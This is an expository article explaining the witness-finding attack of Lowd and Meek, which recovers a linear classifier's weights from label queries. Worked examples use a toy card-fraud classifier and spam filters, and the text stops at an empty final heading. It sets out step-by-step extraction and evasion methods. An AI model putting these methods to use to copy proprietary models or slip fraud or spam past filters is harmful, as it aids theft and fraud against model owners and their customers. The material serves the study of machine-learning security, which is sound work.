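# Witness-finding attacks: recovering the weights of a linear classifier from its yes-or-no answers

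## Linear classifiers and what an attacker can ask them

A witness-finding attack recovers the parameters of a linear binary classifier from its yes-or-no answers. The attacker never sees the weights, the training data or a confidence score, but submits chosen inputs, notes which come back positive, and works out how heavily the classifier weighs each feature. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, described the method while studying how spammers get past email filters. Researchers now class it as model stealing (also called "model extraction"), the family of attacks that copy all or part of a machine-learning model by querying it.

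### The classifier

Suppose a bank wants to flag suspicious card payments. Each payment becomes a list of n numbers, its features, written x. The classifier has one weight for each feature, written w, and a threshold T. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products, and returns a positive label if the sum exceeds the threshold:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Otherwise it returns a negative label. The sum w·x is the score.

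For example, a classifier of payments might use two features, the amount in hundreds of euros and the age of the account in years, with weights 2 and −3 and a threshold of 4. A payment of €800 from a two-year-old account scores 16 − 6 = 10, so the classifier flags it. A payment of €400 from the same account scores 8 − 6 = 2 and goes through. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where w·x = T, which is where the label changes. It is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane in general.

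Several familiar models take this form once trained, although their training procedures have little in common. A naive Bayes classifier, for years a standard choice in spam filtering, treats the features as independent within each class. When each feature records whether a word is present, the evidence from the separate words multiplies, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each word adds a fixed amount to the score. With other kinds of feature, the boundary can curve. A linear support vector machine uses the hyperplane that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

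Logistic regression is also a linear classifier, although it outputs a probability. It computes that probability by passing the score through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because the sigmoid always rises, a cutoff on the probability is equivalent to a cutoff on the score. The probability is at least α exactly when the score is at least ln(α/(1 − α)), which is 0 for a cutoff of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a cutoff of 0.9. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* for any monotonic, invertible function of a linear score. With two classes, the maximum entropy models that Lowd and Meek attacked are equivalent to logistic regression.

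Linear models predict less accurately than more complex ones on many tasks, but they remain in use because people can interpret them. Otto and colleagues note that banking and other highly regulated fields often restrict nonlinear predictors, and that the Basel Committee's framework, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk all stress explainability and documentation.

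### What the labels leave open

Multiplying the weights and threshold of the bank's classifier by ten gives weights of 20 and −30 and a threshold of 40. The €800 payment now scores 100 instead of 10, but it and every other payment keep the same labels because the threshold has grown by the same factor. For any positive number c, w·x > T holds exactly when (cw)·x > cT holds, so an attacker can't distinguish (w, T) from (cw, cT), however many labels they collect. A negative factor reverses the inequality and so swaps the two labels.

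Labels determine the n weights and the threshold up to one positive factor, because two linear classifiers that agree on every possible input share a boundary, and two equations describe the same hyperplane only if one is a multiple of the other. This leaves n numbers to find instead of n + 1. Lowd and Meek simplify the bookkeeping by picking a feature whose weight is not zero, setting that weight to 1 or −1 according to its sign, and scaling the others by the same factor.

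The lost factor does not matter to an attacker who only wants to reproduce the classifier's decisions, but in logistic regression the scale of the weights also affects the model's confidence. At a cutoff of 0.5, a model that scores an input at 1 and a model that scores it at 10 return the same label, but the first gives a probability of 73% and the second gives one above 99.99%. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore copy every decision at that cutoff without learning the probabilities.

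Lowd and Meek define the gap of x as |w·x − T|, the amount by which the score would have to change to reach the threshold. The flagged payment in the example has a gap of 6, and the payment that went through has a gap of 2. The attacker cannot observe a gap directly, and its size also scales with the arbitrary factor c. But the attacker can find out how far one feature has to move before the label changes, which is the gap divided by the size of the feature's weight. For the flagged payment, the amount would have to fall by 6/2 = 3 hundred euros, or the account would have to be 6/3 = 2 years older. The whole attack depends on the fact that both distances start from the same gap, so it cancels when the attacker compares them. Here the distances are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3.

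To find such a distance, the attacker can use only label queries, each of which submits a chosen input and returns its class label. Learning theorists call this a "membership query", and Otto and colleagues call it a "factual query" to distinguish it from a counterfactual query, which returns the nearest input with the opposite label. A label query yields at most one bit, so the attacker needs a series of them to locate a point on the boundary. In a line search, the attacker moves an input along one direction and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label must change. Between the €400 that passed and the €800 that did not, nine halvings narrow the switching point (€500) to within a euro.

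### What the attacker has to assume

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the target is linear but does not know its weights. Security researchers call this grey-box access. Linearity is often a reasonable guess for a spam filter of 2005 or a credit score today. If the guess is wrong and the boundary curves, the procedure still produces numbers, but they describe the boundary only near the place where the attacker measured it.

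A much stronger assumption is that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, that these features are continuous, and that the attacker can set each one to any value without changing the others. Otto and colleagues state this formally by taking the input space to be all of n-dimensional real space. Lowd and Meek admit that free choice of inputs is an idealization. They write that an attacker can make educated guesses about the features in many domains, but that in others the mapping from a real object to its features is too obscure for anyone to build inputs to order. In the toy bank, a fraudster can choose the amount of a payment to the cent but has to wait for an account to age, and no account has a negative age. The assumption fails for Boolean features, since a word is either in the message or not, and a line search has no intermediate values to try.

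The answers also have to be exact and repeatable, so the same input must get the same label each time, and the weights and threshold must stay fixed during the attack. The line search discards half of the remaining interval after each answer, so one wrong label early on sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question, along with filters whose owners retrain them so often that recovered weights may soon be useless.

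Finally, the attacker needs one positive and one negative input to begin with. Lowd and Meek don't consider this a great burden in most domains. A spammer, for example, can use the spam as the positive input and any ordinary email as the negative one. An attacker who can set features freely can find a pair by choosing almost any direction v and submitting tv and −tv for a large t. Unless w·v is exactly zero, one score rises without limit as t grows and the other falls without limit, so the labels must differ once t is large enough. Finding a first pair can be difficult only when the inputs have to look like real payments or real emails.

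Lowd and Meek set no fixed limit on the number of queries. They require only that it grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is a theoretical standard of efficiency. Commercial prediction services charge by the query or impose daily limits, so the actual number matters a good deal to an attacker who uses one.

### Evasion as the original goal

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues worked out how an adversary should best respond to a classifier, assuming the adversary knows it perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this assumption was unrealistic and asked what an adversary could learn by experiment. Their spammer sends messages to a test account behind the target filter and watches which ones the filter blocks, so each message is a label query.

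This spammer cares about the weights only if they help produce a message that passes the filter and stays as close as possible to the original sales pitch. Lowd and Meek measure closeness by a cost, the sum over all features of aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. They define adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) as the problem of finding the lowest-cost input that the classifier labels negative, or one within a constant factor of the lowest cost, using polynomially many queries.

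With continuous features, knowing the weights nearly solves this problem. Each unit of cost put into changing feature i shifts the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ, so the attacker should change only the feature with the highest ratio. In the bank example, if a fraudster minds giving up €100 as much as finding an account one year older, the ratios are 2 for the amount and 3 for the account's age. The fraudster should therefore look for an older account and keep the amount at €800.

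An attacker can evade a classifier without recovering its weights. In an extreme case that Lowd and Meek describe, all inputs cost the same, so the negative input the attacker already has is as good as any other and evasion takes no queries. For Boolean features, they settle for evasion with partial knowledge of the classifier. Conversely, an attacker who has the exact parameters can find the lowest-cost evasion for any well-behaved cost function without sending another query.

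Attackers also have uses for the weights besides evading a filter. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, distinguish two motives for stealing a model. Some attackers want a working copy they can use without fees or daily caps, and others want to learn how a model works internally so that they can mount attacks that require that knowledge. Lowd and Meek's spammer belongs to the second group, while a rival bank that wanted the fraud score for its own customers would belong to the first and would not care about evasion.

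Lowd and Meek called their algorithm FindContinuousWeights. The name "witness-finding attack" comes from Oliynyk and colleagues, who surveyed more than a hundred papers on model stealing and its defences. It refers to the first step, in which the attacker finds a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature and receive different labels (such as the €800 and €400 payments). The name leaves out the line searches that then measure the weights, but it distinguishes the method from later attacks that solve equations or train a substitute model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the method as the earliest model stealing attack and date most of the literature from 2016 onwards.

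### A precedent in digital watermarking

That claim of priority may well be right within machine learning, but researchers in digital watermarking had met essentially the same problem in the 1990s. A digital watermark is a pattern that a publisher adds to an image or a recording, too faint for people to notice but strong enough for a detector to find. In the simplest schemes, the detector correlates the image with the secret pattern by multiplying each pixel by the matching element of the pattern and adding up the products. If the detector reports a watermark whenever that sum passes a threshold, it is a linear binary classifier with the pixels as its features and the secret pattern as its weight vector.

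Publishers wanted the public to have such detectors, which raised the question of what a hostile owner could learn from one. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, treated the public detector as an oracle that leaks up to one bit about the watermark in each experiment, and proposed a way to cut the leak by orders of magnitude. Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, asked, for a large class of watermarking schemes, whether an attacker could deduce the secret from a black-box detector and how complex this would be.

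Few people noted the resemblance until Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) compared the two fields in *Forgotten Siblings*. They found that attackers in both commonly locate the decision boundary by line search, then combine the points they find to reconstruct the model or the watermark. For this strategy they cite Lowd and Meek and two watermarking papers, one of them by Mansour and Tewfik (2002). The boundary search is therefore at least three years older than the attack on spam filters, and the problem it solves is older still. Lowd and Meek seem to have arrived at the search independently, since none of the seven entries in their reference list is on watermarking. This fits Quiring and colleagues' account of two communities working in parallel without noticing each other.

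## Finding two inputs that differ in one feature

The attacker starts with a positive and a negative input that usually differ in many features, so the attacker can't tell which difference changed the label. The attacker first replaces them with a sign witness, a positive and a negative input that differ in only one feature. Lowd and Meek show that the attacker can tell from such a pair whether that feature's weight is positive or negative.

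### Why a witness gives the sign of a weight

Write s⁺ for the positive input of the pair, s⁻ for the negative one, and f for the feature in which they differ. The proof takes three lines:

1. The labels mean that w·s⁺ > T and w·s⁻ ≤ T.
2. Subtracting one score from the other gives w·s⁺ − w·s⁻ > 0.
3. Every other feature has the same value in both inputs, so its terms cancel, leaving w_f(s⁺_f − s⁻_f) > 0.

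A product is positive only if both factors have the same sign, so the weight of f is positive if the positive input has the larger value of f, and negative if it has the smaller one. The attacker chose both values and so knows which is larger. In the bank example, the flagged payment of €800 and the unflagged payment of €400 came from the same account, so the amount must have a positive weight.

The proof also shows that this weight is not zero, which matters because the attack then measures all the other weights against it.

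### The FindWitness routine

For example, a classifier might have three features, with weights w = (4, −2, 1) and threshold T = 6. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold, but has a positive input (2, 0, 1), which scores 8 + 0 + 1 = 9, and a negative input (1.5, 3, 0), which scores 6 − 6 + 0 = 0.

Lowd and Meek's FindWitness routine starts at the positive input and changes one feature at a time to its value in the negative input. The attacker queries the classifier after each change and stops when the label turns negative. The attacker sees only the labels, not the scores below.

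| Input | Latest change | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0, 1) | none | 9 | positive |
| (1.5, 0, 1) | feature 1, from 2 to 1.5 | 7 | positive |
| (1.5, 3, 1) | feature 2, from 0 to 3 | 1 | negative |

The last two inputs are a sign witness for feature 2. That feature is 0 in the positive input and 3 in the negative one, so s⁺_f − s⁻_f is −3 and its weight must be negative.

The label must change at some step because the sequence starts with a positive input and, if carried through to the end, reaches the negative input that the attacker started with. The inputs just before and after that step have different labels and differ in only one feature.

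Lowd and Meek give an upper bound of n queries, one for each feature. The attacker can skip any feature that already has the same value in both inputs, and doesn't need to query the last input in the sequence because its label is already known. So if the two starting inputs differ in d features, d − 1 queries are enough. Here d is 3, and the routine used two queries.

The attacker can change the features in any order, but the order affects which witness the search finds. Changing feature 1 and then feature 3 gives scores of 9, 7 and 6. A score of 6 does not exceed the threshold, so the label changes at feature 3. Changing feature 3 and then feature 1 gives 9, 8 and 6, so the label changes at feature 1. In the other four orders, the label changes at feature 2. Feature 2 lowers the score by 6, compared with 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 3. The search tends to find features that have a large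 effect on the score.

In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek run the routine in the opposite direction. They start with a legitimate email, remove the words that the spam message lacks, and then add words from the spam until the filter blocks the result. The message is now only just spam, so they add dictionary words to it one at a time to see which ones get it through. They warn that the two messages in the witness may differ by the word with the largest weight in the filter, in which case few other words, or none, would get the blocked message through. They report that this is rare in practice and suggest starting again from a different pair of emails if it happens.

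FindWitness uses only feature values that occur in one of the two starting inputs, so unlike the line searches later in the attack, it works for features that are either present or absent. But the attacker has to be able to change every feature in which the inputs differ. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers could swap only words in the body of an email, and some of them never found a witness.

### Finding a witness by bisection

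An attacker can find a witness with far fewer queries by bisecting on the number of features changed. The attacker first puts the d differing features in a fixed order. Let zₖ be the positive input with its first k features changed to match the negative input, so that z₀ is the original positive input and z_d is the original negative one. The attacker queries the middle input in this sequence, which replaces z₀ as an end of the interval if it is positive and z_d if it is negative. The attacker repeats this on the new interval until its ends differ in one feature.

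Each new input replaces the end that shares its label, so the two ends always have different labels. When the ends are one change apart, they form a sign witness. Each query halves the interval, so the search takes about log₂ d queries, rounded up, and never more than about log₂ n. Two emails that differ in 300 words need at most 9 queries, compared with up to 299 for FindWitness. Programmers use the same method to find which of many changes broke a program.

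In the three-feature example, bisection saves no queries. The attacker queries z₁ = (1.5, 0, 1), which is positive, and then z₂ = (1.5, 3, 1), which is negative, so the search takes two queries and returns the same witness as before.

Bisection and FindWitness can return different witnesses, since the label may change more than once as the attacker changes features. Suppose the negative input is (3, 3, −1) instead, and the attacker changes feature 2 first, then feature 1, then feature 3. The scores are 9, 3, 7 and 5, so the labels are positive, negative, positive and negative. FindWitness stops at the first label change and returns feature 2. A bisection that first queries the input with two features changed gets a positive answer, discards the earlier inputs, and returns feature 3. Both results are correct, because the proof of the sign applies to any witness.

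Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, prove the bound for Boolean functions and describe the procedure as folklore. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) gives a variant that changes whole blocks of features. It returns two inputs that differ only within one block, and the number of queries it needs depends on the number of blocks, not the number of features. The pair identifies a block that affects the label, but it is a sign witness only if the inputs differ in just one feature.

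FindWitness has one advantage over bisection when answers are slow. The attacker can work out all the intermediate inputs in advance and send them in one batch, whereas each query in a bisection depends on the previous answer. A spammer who has to wait for every test email to be delivered or blocked might rather send 299 at once than nine in succession.

### What depends on linearity

Neither way of finding a witness relies on the classifier being linear. Both need only two starting inputs with different labels, so they work just as well on a decision tree or a neural network, provided that the attacker can submit the intermediate inputs. The Lowd-Meek attack as a whole works only for linear binary models, as *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) states.

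For an arbitrary classifier, the pair shows only that the feature can affect the label, and in which direction the label changed between those two inputs. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon use witnesses in this weaker sense to find which variables a decision tree depends on.

In a linear classifier, raising a given feature moves the score in the same direction for every input. Raising feature f by t changes the score by w_f·t, whatever the values of the other features. So if raising feature 2 can turn one positive input negative, it can never turn a negative input positive. This may not hold for a nonlinear classifier. For example, if a filter flags both very small and very large payments, raising the amount can cause a very small payment to no longer be flagged, but can also cause a moderate one to be flagged.

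Mathematicians call a function unate if each variable can push the output only up or only down. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) notes that all linear threshold functions are unate, but that some unate functions, such as X₁X₂ ∨ X₃X₄, are not linear. A bank would use this rule if it flagged any payment that was both large and foreign, or that came from a new account at night. Each of the four features can only make a flag more likely, so a feature's sign can be found from one pair of inputs and holds for all others.

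Yet no set of weights reproduces the rule. Flagging the two combinations requires w₁ + w₂ > T and w₃ + w₄ > T, so the four weights must add up to more than 2T. But the bank does not flag a large payment from a new account, or a foreign payment at night, if nothing else about it is suspicious. This requires w₁ + w₃ ≤ T and w₂ + w₄ ≤ T, so their sum must also be no more than 2T.

An attacker can use witnesses to check the assumption that the target is linear. Two witnesses for the same feature that point in opposite directions prove that the classifier is not unate, and therefore not linear. *Testing Unateness Nearly Optimally* (Chen and Waingarten, 2019) uses this idea to test Boolean functions. Its algorithm rejects a function only after finding such a contradiction, so it never rejects a unate one. If a function is far from unate, the algorithm rejects it with probability at least 2/3. The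 number of queries grows roughly as n^(2/3), where n is the number of features.

Chen and Waingarten explain why bisecting between random pairs of inputs can fail to find two witnesses that contradict each other. If the variables with a consistent direction change the label much more often than those that reverse direction, nearly every bisection returns a consistent variable. In the hard case they describe, a random path may cross on the order of √n label changes caused by consistent variables and only a handful caused by the others.

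Even a thorough test would not establish that the target is linear, because the bank's rule with two combinations is nonlinear and would pass every time. The test can save an attacker from measuring weights that don't exist only when some feature counts toward yes for some inputs and toward no for others.

### What a witness leaves open

A witness does not give the size of the weight. In the example, the attacker has seen the labels of the two starting inputs and the two queries. All four labels would be the same if the weight of feature 2 were −200 or −0.5 instead of −2, with everything else unchanged.

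The attacker also can't learn the signs of the other weights from the witness for feature 2. A classifier with weights (−4, −2, −1) and a threshold of −10 scores the four inputs at −9, −7, −13 and −12. It labels the first two positive and the others negative, as the real classifier does, even though its weights for features 1 and 3 have the opposite signs to the real ones. If changing a feature leaves the label the same, the attacker can't conclude that the feature has zero weight. Changing feature 1 from 2 to 1.5 lowered the real classifier's score by 2 but left it above the threshold.

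To find the sign of another weight, the attacker can search again with the known feature held fixed. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon do this in their algorithm for decision trees. They give every variable they have already found the same value in both starting inputs, so each successful search must return a new one. In our example, the attacker would set feature 2 to 0 in both starting inputs, giving (2, 0, 1) and (1.5, 0, 0). A query shows that (1.5, 0, 0) is still negative. The attacker already knows that (1.5, 0, 1) is positive, and the two inputs differ only in feature 3, so the weight of feature 3 must be positive. One more query shows that (2, 0, 0) is positive, so the weight of feature 1 is positive too.

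This gives all three signs in four queries, but it works only while the two ends have different labels. Once their labels match, the attacker has to find another starting pair. With Boolean features, Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a chosen feature has a witness is NP-complete. With continuous features, every feature with a non-zero weight has a witness, because the attacker can start from any input and move that feature far enough to change the label.

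A witness limits how far its two inputs can be from the boundary. One score is above the threshold and the other is at or below it, so their gaps add up to the difference between the scores, which is |w_f| × |s⁺_f − s⁻_f|. In the example, the gaps are 1 and 5, and their sum is 2 × 3 = 6. The attacker doesn't know that |w_f| is 2, but can choose the scale so that the weight of feature 2 is −1. On that scale the gaps are 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to 3, the difference between the attacker's two chosen values of feature 2. The attacker knows this total but not how it divides between the two inputs, because the label could change anywhere between 0 and 3.

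## Measuring every weight against the first one

FindWitness ended with a positive input (1.5, 0, 1) and a negative input (1.5, 3, 1), which differ only in feature 2. FindContinuousWeights, the main algorithm of Lowd and Meek, uses such a pair to measure all the other weights. The attacker also supplies two numbers. The precision ε is the relative error allowed in each weight, and the ratio bound δ is the smallest ratio that the attacker expects between the sizes of any two non-zero weights. The algorithm has four steps:

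1. Set the weight of the witnessed feature f to 1 if the positive input has the larger value of f, and to −1 otherwise.
2. Bisect on feature f between the two inputs until there is a negative input with a gap below ε/4.
3. Subtract w_f from feature f of that input, which moves it one unit further from the boundary.
4. For every other feature, check whether a move of 1/δ in either direction changes the label. If neither does, set the weight to 0. Otherwise, run a line search for the distance t at which the label changes, and set the size of the weight to 1/t.

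### The steps on the running example

The classifier in the example has weights (4, −2, 1) and a threshold of 6. Step 1 sets the weight of feature 2 to −1, which divides the weights and threshold by two, so the attacker is now looking for weights of (2, −1, 0.5) and a threshold of 3. All later scores and gaps use this scale.

In step 2, the attacker bisects between 0 and 3, the two values of feature 2 in the witness. As with the original witness, the gaps of the two ends add up to the width of the interval, so the attacker knows when to stop without seeing any scores. Suppose for now that the bisection is perfect. It finds the boundary point (1.5, 0.5, 1), which scores 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

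Step 3 subtracts −1 from feature 2, giving (1.5, 1.5, 1). This input scores 2, so its gap is 1. Subtracting w_f lowers the score by w_f² = 1 whether the weight is 1 or −1, so the attacker doesn't need separate rules for the two signs.

The attacker now has a negative input with a known gap, and in step 4 closes that gap with one feature at a time. Raising feature 1 by t adds 2t to the score, which reaches the threshold at t = 0.5. Raising feature 3 by t adds 0.5t, which reaches it at t = 2. In general |w_i| × t equals the gap, so a gap of 1 makes the size of the weight 1/t. Here that gives 2 and 0.5. Both features had to go up to turn a negative input positive, so both weights are positive, and the result is (2, −1, 0.5). (Lowd and Meek's pseudocode assigns the output of the line search directly to the weight, which is correct only if the search returns the reciprocal of the distance.)

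The attacker doesn't know whether t is closer to a thousandth or a thousand, so the line search begins by finding its rough size. The attacker might start with a move of 1. If the label doesn't change, the attacker doubles the move until it does. If the label does change, the attacker halves the move until it changes back. This leaves t between two values, one twice the other, and the attacker then locates it by bisection.

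A query can land exactly on the boundary, as it would at t = 0.5 in this idealized example. This does no harm, because the midpoint is an end of whichever half the search keeps, so the interval still contains the boundary. Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf (2026) make this point about a similar bisection in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions*.

### Recovering the threshold

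FindContinuousWeights returns only the weights, but the attacker can compute the threshold from any boundary point, because the score there equals the threshold. In the example, the threshold is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The attacker already has the boundary point from step 2, so this takes no further queries. The recovered weights, (2, −1, 0.5), and threshold, 3, are half the true values.

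Lowd and Meek's spammer doesn't need the threshold. The spammer runs one more line search from the ideal message, along the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the filter lets the message through. An attacker who wants a working copy of the classifier must also estimate the threshold, and any errors in the weights carry over into that estimate.

### How large the errors can be

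In practice the attacker stops each search at a finite precision. If ε = 0.04, then ε/4 is 0.01. Nine halvings of the interval from 0 to 3 leave a width of about 0.006, with the negative end at 0.5039. The gap there is 0.0039, so after step 3 it is 1.0039 instead of 1. The attacker then runs each line search until the ends of the interval are within 1% of each other, and uses the upper end as t.

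| Feature | Exact distance | Interval found | Estimated weight | Correct weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5020 | 0.5000 to 0.5039 | 1.984 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.0078 | 2.0000 to 2.0156 | 0.496 | 0.5 |

Both estimates are about 0.8% too low, well within the 4% allowed.

To see why the error always stays within ε, write g for the gap after step 3 and t* for the exact distance at which the label changes. The size of the weight is g/t*. The attacker knows neither number and reports 1/t, where t is the upper end of the interval. The correct weight divided by the estimate is therefore

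(g/t*) ÷ (1/t) = g × (t/t*)

The gap g is between 1 and 1 + ε/4, because step 2 left a gap of less than ε/4 and the attacker then moved one unit away. The ratio t/t* is also between 1 and 1 + ε/4, because the line search stopped at that precision. The correct weight is therefore at least as large as the estimate and at most (1 + ε/4)² times as large. This factor equals 1 + ε/2 + ε²/16, which is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8. For small ε the error is at most about ε/2, half of what the 1 + ε bound allows.

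The error in g shrinks all the other weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios to each other, but the error in t differs from feature to feature. If the attacker instead reports the lower end of each interval, the two errors act in opposite directions, and each estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε/4 of the correct weight, above or below. In the example, the lower ends are 0.5 and 2, which happen to give the correct weights.

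Lowd and Meek state the result as Theorem 5.1. If the ratio between the sizes of any two non-zero weights is at least δ, an attacker with one positive and one negative input can find each weight within a factor of 1 + ε with a polynomial number of queries.

### From errors in weights to errors in labels

A copy with slightly wrong weights still gives the right label to any input far enough from the boundary. Write ŵ and T̂ for the copy's weights and threshold. For an input x, the difference between score and threshold changes by at most Σ|ŵᵢ − wᵢ||xᵢ| + |T̂ − T| when the copy replaces the original. Each weight is off by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the copy can mislabel x only if

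gap(x) ≤ ε Σ|wᵢxᵢ| + |T̂ − T|

Using the estimates from the table and the negative input from step 2, the attacker calculates a threshold of 2.969 instead of 3. The original positive input (2, 0, 1) has a gap of 1.5. Its terms are 4, 0 and 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.04 × 4.5 + 0.031, or about 0.21. The gap is larger than this, so the copy is certain to label the input correctly.

The input (200, 398, 4) is also positive, with a score of 400 − 398 + 2 = 4 and a gap of 1. But the copy scores it at 0.88 and labels it negative. The copy's weight for feature 1 is off by only 0.8%, but this lowers the score by more than 3 points when that feature is 200. The two large terms nearly cancel, so the gap is too small to absorb the error. A small relative error in every weight therefore doesn't guarantee a small error in the score.

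The attacker can do better by choosing where to measure. Let z be the negative input from step 2, so that T̂ = ŵ·z. The errors in the threshold and the weights then partly cancel for inputs close to z, and the copy can mislabel x only if

gap(x) ≤ ε Σ|wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)| + gap(z)

The copy is most reliable near the point where the attacker measured the weights, so a rival bank that mostly handles payments of a few hundred euros should start the attack from payments of that size.

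The number of wrong labels depends on how many real inputs lie close to the boundary. Krivcenko and colleagues bound the share of inputs on which two linear classifiers disagree, assuming the features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. When both weight vectors are scaled to length 1, this share is at most half the distance between them, plus the difference between the thresholds divided by √(2π). In the example, the two parts are about 0.15% and 0.21%, so the copy disagrees with the original on fewer than 4 inputs in 1,000. Real payments don't follow this distribution, and a fraudster who deliberately stays close to the boundary would encounter errors far more often.

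### The zero test and the choice of δ

If a feature has zero weight, no move along it ever changes the label, and a line search that kept doubling would never end. The algorithm avoids this by first trying a move of 1/δ up and a move of 1/δ down. The starting input is negative, and only one direction can raise its score, so at most one of the two answers is positive. If one is positive, the feature's weight is nonzero, and the direction of that move gives its sign. If both are negative, the attacker takes the weight to be zero.

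A move of 1/δ changes the score by |w_i|/δ, which is at least 1 for any weight of size δ or more. But the gap may be slightly larger than 1, and the score has to exceed the threshold, not just reach it. A weight of size δ or barely more can therefore fail the test.

The running example gives such a case if the attacker finds a witness for feature 1 instead of feature 2. The scaled weights are then (1, −0.5, 0.25). The smallest ratio between two of them is 0.25, so δ = 0.25 meets the condition of Theorem 5.1. The attacker tests feature 3 with a move of 4, which raises the score by exactly 1. Because the gap is at least 1, the score never passes the threshold, and the attacker wrongly concludes that feature 3 has zero weight.

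A slightly longer test step fixes this. A move of (1 + ε/4)/δ changes the score by at least 1 + ε/4 for every weight that the theorem covers, which is always more than the gap. With ε = 0.04, the attacker moves feature 3 by 4.04 instead of 4, which raises the score by 1.01. The longer step needs no extra queries, so the theorem still holds, but the algorithm as Lowd and Meek wrote it can miss a weight. This happens only when the witnessed feature is among the heaviest in the classifier and the tested one is among the lightest, which is not so unlikely because FindWitness tends to stop at features with a large effect.

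Attackers rarely know δ. For evasion, Lowd and Meek derive a suitable value from the costs of changing each feature. With the witnessed weight set to 1 or −1, feature i changes the score more per unit of cost than feature f only if |w_i| > a_i/a_f. The spammer can ignore features whose weights fall below this ratio, so δ can be the smallest ratio between two costs. In the bank example the two costs are equal, so δ is 1 and the spammer can treat any weight smaller in magnitude than the witnessed one as zero.

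An attacker who wants a copy has no such shortcut and has to guess δ. If the guess is too high, the copy leaves out weights smaller than δ. Each missing weight changes the score by less than δ per unit of its feature, which hardly matters for a feature that varies between 0 and 1 but could matter a great deal for an amount in cents. A low guess is safer. It requires a longer test step, but a longer step takes no more queries, provided that the feature can move that far.

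### When recovery is exact

Oliynyk and colleagues write that the attack extracts the weights exactly and so produces a copy that performs as well as the target. Exact extraction needs a further assumption, because a line search only narrows a weight down to an interval. Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker knows how many bits it takes to write down the classifier. If that number is size(c), every weight has a magnitude between 2^(−size(c)) and 2^size(c), and they conclude that ε = δ = 2^(−2·size(c)) is enough to find the weights exactly.

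The attacker can recover a ratio between weights exactly if only finitely many weights are possible, because two different ratios then can't be arbitrarily close. If the weights are whole numbers, any two different ratios p/q and p′/q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′). Once the interval around the true ratio is narrow enough to contain only one possible ratio, the attacker rounds to it.

In the running example, suppose the attacker knows the weights are whole numbers from −9 to 9. The estimate of 1.984 for feature 1 and the error bound of (1.01)² mean that its weight is between 1.984 and 2.025 times that of feature 2 in size. The only ratio of whole numbers up to 9 that falls between these bounds is 2. For feature 3 the bounds are 0.496 and 0.506, and the only possible ratio is 1/2. The attacker now knows the weights are exactly in the ratio 4 to −2 to 1, although none of the line searches was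 especially precise.

Trained models seldom have weights this simple. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) treat a linear classifier as a neural network with no hidden layers and assume that the target uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Two different ratios of such numbers can agree to about 30 digits, but the attacker can't submit a value of t with that many digits. A single line search will therefore usually recover a ratio to about 15 digits, not exactly. Chen and colleagues count an extraction as a success if the copy's output is a fixed positive multiple of the target's, so the attacker doesn't need to recover the original parameters.

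### Bounded ranges

The steps above move features as far as the arithmetic requires, and Chen and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* instead assumes that every continuous feature has a minimum and a maximum, which is closer to what a real service accepts. Such limits affect the zero test first, because with δ = 0.001 it moves a feature by 1,000 units in each direction.

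The line search can fail too. If feature 3 in the example has to stay between 0 and 2, the attacker can't raise it from 1 to 3, where the label changes.

The step in the algorithm does not have to be one unit long, however. If the attacker moves feature 2 away from the boundary by s instead of 1, the gap is about s and the size of a weight is s/t. With s = 0.25, the label changes when feature 3 reaches 1.5, which is within its range, and the weight is again 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. To keep the same relative error, the attacker has to locate the first boundary point four times as precisely, which takes two more halvings. If the feature can't be raised far enough, the attacker can also start on the positive side of the boundary and lower it.

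There are some features the attacker can't change. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), which generalizes the evasion problem to classifiers with curved boundaries, drops these features from the search. This doesn't hurt an attacker who only wants to evade the classifier, but it limits one who wants to copy it. A fixed feature adds the same amount to every score, so its contribution becomes part of the measured threshold, and the copy is correct only for inputs that share that feature's value.

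A service that rescales its inputs before classifying them causes an attacker little trouble. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* notes that, for linear models, the rescaling can be applied to the weights instead. If a bank divides every amount by 50 and then multiplies it by a weight of 100, the attacker only needs to copy a classifier that multiplies the raw amount by 2.

### Whole numbers and rounding

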